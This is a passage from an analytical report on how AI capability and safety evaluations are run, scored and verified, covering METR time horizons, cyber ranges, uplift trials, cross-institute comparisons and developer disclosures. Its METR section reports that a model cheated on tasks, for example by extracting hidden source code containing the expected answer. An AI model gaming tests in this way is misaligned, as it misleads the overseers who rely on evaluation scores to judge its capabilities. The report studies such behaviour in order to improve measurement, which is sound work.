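3. The model attempts each task six times in a harness that METR has adjusted on a separate, smaller set of tasks.
4. Programs and people look for runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers correct the scores.
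5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the formula that Stewart and colleagues used for refusals, with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. As an invented example, take a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. It would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

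People's working time provides the unit here, as the dried serum did for antitoxin. This makes the result easy to picture but also easy to misread. A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 2 hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's comparison is with a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced member of staff would often be faster.

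#### Precision at the top of the range

The measurement works best when the suite contains both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," METR's David Rein warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

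In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Soon afterwards, METR described even the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost all of it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

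#### Three scores for one model

METR's (2026) estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, either by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness.

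| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model. A developer that had declared a horizon below 40 hours would have met that limit under the first rule but not under the other two.

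Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants valid work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Counting the runs as successes gives credit for finding faults in the test, a skill that may be worth knowing about but that the horizon isn't meant to measure.

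METR did not regard any of the three values as robust. It still concluded, mainly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend, that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post and to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

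#### Longer tasks and real work

METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks, whose human times METR estimated, and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

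Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. If these tasks were comparable with METR's, the 50% horizon would be a few hours at most, not a week. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

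Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. METR already warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam's criticism is therefore strong against anyone who cites a model's horizon to declare that it "can do a week of a researcher's work", but much weaker against the narrower claim about METR's own tasks. The two sets of figures also come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human times, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of METR's error.

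The time horizon resembles an assay more closely than most tests of autonomy do. METR publishes its analysis code and results, numbers its task suites and reports confidence intervals. Another tester can repeat the calculation but can't rerun every task, because some are private. The time horizon also has no agreed acceptance limit, so someone would still have to decide how long is too long.

### A 32-step cyber range

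A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one that takes 32 steps to complete. In one set of results, a model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. A later result was 6 of 10 runs.

A range of this kind has a clear advantage over separate hacking exercises, because the model has to connect many steps without help. A single complete run is enough to show that it can. Its success rate is much less certain. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs comes from two calculations:

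- The lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 6.7%.
- The upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 65.2%.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, it is 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap widely. If the true rate hadn't changed between the two sets of runs, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

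Counting only complete runs also discards information. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and one that succeeds 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. A small improvement at each step can double the completion rate. Reporting how far each run got would help a reader distinguish a model that nearly always fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 3.

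The inputs and the definition of success are much clearer here than for a term like "autonomy". But the result applies to one simulated network, and a claim about real organisations would need evidence from other networks, including ones with active defenders.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

The danger of misuse depends on what a person can do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices carry out a simulated version of a threat, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is the uplift.

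Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

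The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the sequence, but so few succeeded that the estimate is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making this kind of measurement a core part of AI safety testing. They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer. In a laboratory it would be harder to arrange, since a language model can't handle a pipette. The main result is the uplift ratio

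U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means no uplift. U is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

One proposal is that studies should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, with a fivefold increase in the success rate (U = 5) as an example. Behavioural research usually gives priority to avoiding false alarms, but the proposal gives priority to avoiding missed detections, because missing a dangerous model is worse. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a study needs about 56 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and about 530 per group for a doubling. Hong and colleagues' trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold increase but far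 too small to detect a doubling with that reliability.

Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set a limit in advance and must show that the effect falls within it. The trial's rough interval would support a claim that these models gave less than a fivefold uplift on these tasks (U = 5), but not a claim that they gave less than a twofold uplift (U = 2).

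The ratio can mislead when few people succeed. An increase from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, while an increase from 20% to 80% gives only U = 4 but enables far more people. An infinite ratio can also arise by chance. Suppose 1.3% of people could complete a task with or without AI. In a trial with 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the other, there is about a 23% chance that somebody in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the other does. The warning would then appear even though AI made no difference. Reporting the number of successes in each group alongside the ratio would let readers notice this.

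Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so uplift trials need proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks along several dimensions and checking whether performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones, with an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. This is a modest requirement, and meeting it on safe tasks doesn't test whether the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task.

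Of the tests described here, uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm that misuse declarations are about, but they are the hardest to repeat. A large trial can take months, by which time the developer may have released a new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Another trial would be run only as a spot check or when the estimate passes a set limit. The estimate would take little effort, but it would again rely on benchmarks as proxies, and somebody would first have to run enough trials to establish that the relationship holds.

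## Repeat measurements and how far they disagree

A confidence interval from one test covers chance variation but not the effect of who ran the test and how they set it up. To measure that effect, several testers have to measure the same thing and compare results. Laboratories in chemistry and medicine do this routinely. The nearest equivalents in AI date from 2024, and usually only two or three teams have run the same test on the same model.

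### What a comparison between laboratories does

Suppose ten laboratories test drinking water for lead. An organiser prepares one large, well-mixed batch, sends each laboratory a bottle and asks it to measure the water several times by the same written procedure. Repeat measurements within a laboratory will differ a little, and the laboratories will also differ from one another. Statisticians combine the two kinds of variation as

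s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

where s_r is the standard deviation of repeat results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the total. The first measures repeatability and the last measures reproducibility.

If s_r is 2 micrograms per litre and s_L is 6, then s_R is about 6.3. Two results from the same laboratory should differ by less than 5.5 micrograms per litre 95% of the time, and two results from different laboratories by less than 17.5. A water company and a regulator whose results differ by 10 would have no reason to suspect each other of cheating.

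If all the laboratories disagree widely, the written procedure is probably too loose. If only one laboratory's result is far from the others, that laboratory probably made a mistake. Organisers commonly expect a laboratory to look for the cause when its result is more than three standard deviations from the accepted value.

A model with published weights is an unusually good sample for such a comparison, because every tester can have an identical copy. But two or three testers are too few to estimate s_L with any precision. The AI exercises have therefore been more useful for finding causes of disagreement than for measuring its usual size.

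### Joint tests by government institutes

The main exercises come from a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute lists members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (UK AISI, 2026).

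In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and transcripts, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the programs that extracted the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about 6 points of the original gap came from the testers' software.

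On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions, while the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The scores, which reward answers for overlapping with the correct text, were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The UK and US reported margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, because they covered chance variation and not the choice of prompt. The teams had all measured the same model correctly but with different amounts of elicitation, so a developer could have honestly declared any of the three scores.

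#### Disagreement between graders

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes in other countries helped translate the prompts and graded the answers in languages their staff knew (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). A language model also graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Its grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

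These disagreements are about as large as the effect the exercise was meant to measure, since the models' scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel, so they need not shift a score by the full amount. But the most common cause of disagreement worked in only one direction. A model would begin with a warning and then give the harmful information anyway, and the grading model would often accept the answer because of the warning.

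The graders' location also mattered. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the legal and cultural standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer a misuse there.

The third exercise tested agents, which are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a long series of actions. In one half, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two grading models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. Sometimes an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while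 some grading models counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

#### Settings that changed the results

The other half of the third exercise examined how much an agent's settings matter. Institutes in the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models with published weights, labelled E and F in the report, on hacking exercises from two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. They gave the agents ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. The table gives the main results from Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

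| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F changed little |
| Token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Extra reasoning instructions in the prompt | Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |
| Removal of the Python or Bash tool | Slightly lower scores, but far more tokens used |
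| Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, and Model F from 56.5% to 8.2% |

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In a statistical model that combined all the runs, temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for one of the two models. Seah and colleagues suggest that raising the temperature did less damage to Model F because its other settings already restricted it to the more probable words. A tester who copied only the temperature from another laboratory's report might therefore not reproduce its result.

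The exercise also illustrates how easily a finding can change in summary. The detailed results attribute the sensitivity to Model E, but the report's key findings attribute it to Model F, as does UK AISI's shorter account.

Even with every setting fixed, there were 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks that Model F solved on some attempts but not on others. Uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

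### Two laboratories, the same 12 scenarios

The closest AI equivalent of the drinking-water comparison is a test that Singapore and South Korea reported in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios in which an agent could leak private information without anyone attacking it. In one, the agent has to email a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its employer is considering suing that company.

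Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 with the same three models, ten times per scenario. They used the same pass criteria and grading model. But each built its own software, so the tools, the limits on run length and the way the agent talked to a simulated user differed. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correct work and safe handling of data.

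| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 percentage points. With about 60 runs each, chance alone would usually produce larger gaps. The sixth pair, for Model B, differs by 23 points. If the two systems were equivalent, a gap that large would occur in about 1% of comparisons, and at least one would occur in about 6% of sets of six. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the two systems, but it could be due to chance.

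Singapore and Korea agreed less on separate parts of the score. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore found that Model B met the most correctness criteria, with 93.5% compared with 86.4% for Model A. Korea found the opposite, with 90.2% for Model A and 84.5% for Model B. A developer could therefore claim first place on correctness for either model by choosing which report to cite.

One cause of disagreement is how testers treat unfinished runs. Singapore and Korea both tested Model C on Korea's scenarios, and it met every correctness criterion in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. But Singapore had excluded 8 of its 60 runs because they reached the length limit, while Korea had excluded none. Counting those 8 as failures would have lowered Singapore's figure to 56.7% and narrowed the gap from 15 points to 7. METR's three values for one model similarly depended on how it counted cheating.

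Safety scores have a related problem, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak a secret in it. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent never reaches the risky step. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, this applied to 37 of 290 criteria in Korea's runs but only 6 in Singapore's. Of the applicable criteria, the model met 87.7% in Korea's runs and 85.2% in Singapore's. (The report prints 80.0% for Singapore, which doesn't match its own count of 242 out of 284.) As a share of all 290 criteria, the figures are 76.6% and 83.4%. The model therefore looks slightly safer in Korea's runs when only applicable criteria are counted, but clearly safer in Singapore's when all of them are.

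The comparison can't reveal faults that the institutes shared. They used the same model to grade the runs and to play the user, so a bias in that model could have affected both sets of results in the same way.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can produce far larger differences than any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

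The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

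| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores were obtained with different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the other harness scores 36 points higher than the Standard harness, and at low effort it scores about 80 points higher. Changing the effort setting moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other. A laboratory that tested the effect of reasoning effort in one harness would therefore learn little about its effect in the other.

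ARC Prize considers Standard scores comparable across developers because every model faces the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It treats the adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, and now publishes both scores with labels.

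OpenAI had argued for the second approach a few weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI objected that its products don't work this way, and that a test should use the settings customers get.

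Both positions are reasonable, but they support different declarations. The Standard score is better evidence that one company's model outperforms another's, while the adapter score is better evidence of what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra. Neither position justifies comparing scores across harnesses, yet TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that reports, including TNW's own, had widely compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score but well short of solving the benchmark.

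### Faults in the test questions

Laboratories can agree and still be wrong if they all use a faulty test. In the third joint exercise, the instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of the mistake. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, so these faults didn't necessarily cause the failures.

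Audits of well-known benchmarks have found errors on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI had chosen those 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500, and the other 362 may contain errors too. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. A model could score higher if it had memorized the expected solutions, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

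OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, found faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems. The 59.4% figure for Verified comes from a selection of frequently failed problems, so the two figures don't mean that Pro is half as faulty as Verified.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark of advanced mathematics problems in June 2026 and reported errors in 42% of the full set. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on the corrected version of that tier, so older scores aren't directly comparable with it. If many of the original errors were wrong answers in the key, a score of 98% on the old version would have been a warning sign, since the model would have had to reproduce the mistakes.

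Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is. When a company is advertising its model's programming skill, the low score harms only the company. But when a company declares that its model is below a dangerous capability threshold, the same faults could let a false declaration pass.

### Whether the tested model is the declared one

All these comparisons assume that the testers had the right model. This is easy to ensure with published weights, but *Silent Updates* found that outsiders generally can't confirm it for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Several methods could help, and they are at very different stages of development.

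#### Identifying the weights

A tester can identify a file of weights by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. Software companies use hashes every day, and anyone who downloads a published model can check its hash. But even if a developer publishes the hash of the model it evaluated, customers still have to trust that its servers are running that file.

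Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to close this gap with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides have approved, without revealing the weights to the inspector or the test questions to the developer. The chip would confirm that the evaluation used the same weights and code as the public service. Nvidia already sells chips with a feature of this kind, but using them to authenticate evaluations between rival states is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the method to become available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

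Checking that the weights match would also not be enough for many declarations. The ARC-AGI-3 scores came from one model and differed only because of the software around it and its settings. A useful check would have to cover the harness, the safety filter and the standing instructions as well.

#### Sealed test sets

A sealed test set is one that the developer can't see in advance. This makes it harder for the developer to train a model on the answers, or to recognise test questions and send them to a better model than the one customers use. ARC Prize, for example, scored Astra on games it calls "Semi-Private", and keeps a separate public set for practice. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could still see the games during the test, because they have to be sent there. Testers can limit the damage by using each question only once.

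Outsiders can't check sealed questions for errors, but an independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement could do so on their behalf.

#### Re-running a sample of the work

An outsider could also repeat part of the developer's evaluation. The developer would keep a record of the inputs, outputs and settings, and the outsider would choose a random sample and rerun it on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the recorded outputs came from a different model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

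An inspector may re-run a sample that includes a false answer and still not recognise it, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Even with randomness turned off, small rounding differences between computers can change a word, and every later word may then change too. The inspector has to be able to tell this variation from the effect of using a different model. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the variation, but they also list unsolved problems, such as detecting code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run. The trusted computing clusters that would run the checks also have to be built.

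Re-running is one part of a larger system that Baker and colleagues propose for international agreements, drawing on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. The system has six largely independent layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors are meant to find undeclared work, since a data centre that uses much more power than its declared activities require may be running an undeclared model.

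The first three layers need substantial research before states could rely on them, and many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. An engineer may know that the company tested one model and released another, and could report this without any new technology. But whistleblowing and interviews work only if someone involved is willing to talk or fails to lie convincingly.

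The system is also limited to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A developer may need far less computing power to fine-tune a model after its evaluation, so a regulator who wanted to detect this would need a narrower check.

#### Comparing a public service with a reference copy

A statistical comparison needs no special hardware. The tester sends the same questions many times to the public service and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Suppose the reference copy recommends Lisbon in 300 of 1,000 replies to a travel question, and the service recommends it in 360 of 1,000. If both were running the same model with the same settings, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in 200 comparisons.

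Gao, Liang and Guestrin demonstrated a more general version in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares whole passages of text instead of single answers. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 were distributed differently from those of the published weights. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may, for example, have compressed the weights to save memory or added its own instructions. But a score measured on the published weights may not apply to such a service.

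Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the service could behave differently on questions the tester didn't ask. The method also requires a reference copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Astra. A customer could instead save a large set of answers on release day and compare later answers with them. This could show that the service had changed, but not whether it was running the evaluated model at release.

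## Reviews of what developers publish

A customer, journalist or regulator who can't run a model can still read what its developer published and ask whether it describes the test well enough for another tester to repeat. Researchers have built a checklist from this question for system cards, which they also call model reports, and have scored safety frameworks in a similar way.

### The STREAM standard

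STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows the standard gives six kinds of information:

- Threat relevance: the danger that the test bears on, the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question.
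- Test construction: the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how the developer checked the grading.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and attempts.
- Performance: a typical score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how well people do on the same test, and who those people were.
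- Interpretation: the conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and the time that staff had to consider the results before release.

The checklist contains 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to a single test because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by humans has different criteria from one graded by a model. A reviewer marks each applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave out details that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

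The marks reflect how well a developer describes its test, so a poor test can still earn a high mark. For example, a developer could earn full credit for carefully describing questions that have little to do with making a weapon. Even when a developer earns full credit, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test because the questions, the harness or the tested version of the model may be private.

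### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM existed. Two of the researchers judged most of the tests separately, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and they invited comments from the companies before finalising the results.

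| Report | Criteria at least partly met | A useful detail | An omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | How OpenAI had changed a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one | Confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | A threshold for each benchmark | An example question from a private test on bioweapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

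For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, so each developer could have improved its report by copying the others. No report met the remaining seven. None of the developers printed an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion. Without the full elicitation details, an outsider could not have repeated the tests exactly.

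A developer can disclose how it ran a test and still mislead readers who don't know what the details imply. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, and mentioned that the models had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

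Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini appeared to beat human experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the other three. But the virology comparison isn't fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people answered a harder format of the test than the model did.

Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. From that number, a reader can estimate how precise a score is. A model that answered 20 correctly would score 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42% to 77%. But without an example question, the reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of making a weapon.

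The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report from spring 2025 probably contained less. They are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Twelve safety frameworks

Unlike system cards, safety frameworks mostly describe what a developer will do later, so a reviewer has to ask whether anyone could tell if the developer had done it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked this about twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They were working for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management.

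The review used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers gave the first scores, two others reviewed them, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

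Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These percentages depend on the weights and on the values that the researchers gave to each level. They don't measure the chance of an accident or the share of risks under control. SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the company G42, as the review discloses.

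The findings about wording are more useful than the ranking for checking a declaration. Many promises leave the company free to act or not, as these examples from the review show.

| Commitment | What an outside checker could establish |
|---|---|
| Naver will evaluate its models every three months, or when performance has grown sixfold | Whether the dates in its test records are more than three months apart |
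| Google DeepMind lists safeguards that it "may include" after a model crosses a misuse threshold | Which safeguards it chose, but not whether it broke a promise |
| xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system that poses a material and unjustifiable risk | Very little, since leaving the system running also fits the wording |
| Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor has the same capability without equivalent protection | Nothing without evidence about the competitor's model |

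Developers leave the details of other promises until later. Anthropic specified how it would prevent misuse at the second of its numbered safety levels, but for the third it mostly described the outcomes it wanted, and it set no threshold for safeguards at the fourth. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without committing to them. A company may have good reason to wait, because it doesn't yet know which safeguards will work. But a regulator can't judge whether an unspecified safeguard will be adequate, and the company can choose its standard after seeing what its model can do.

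Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". xAI set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, a limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted questions, though it covers only biology and chemistry. Stelling and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no company set one.

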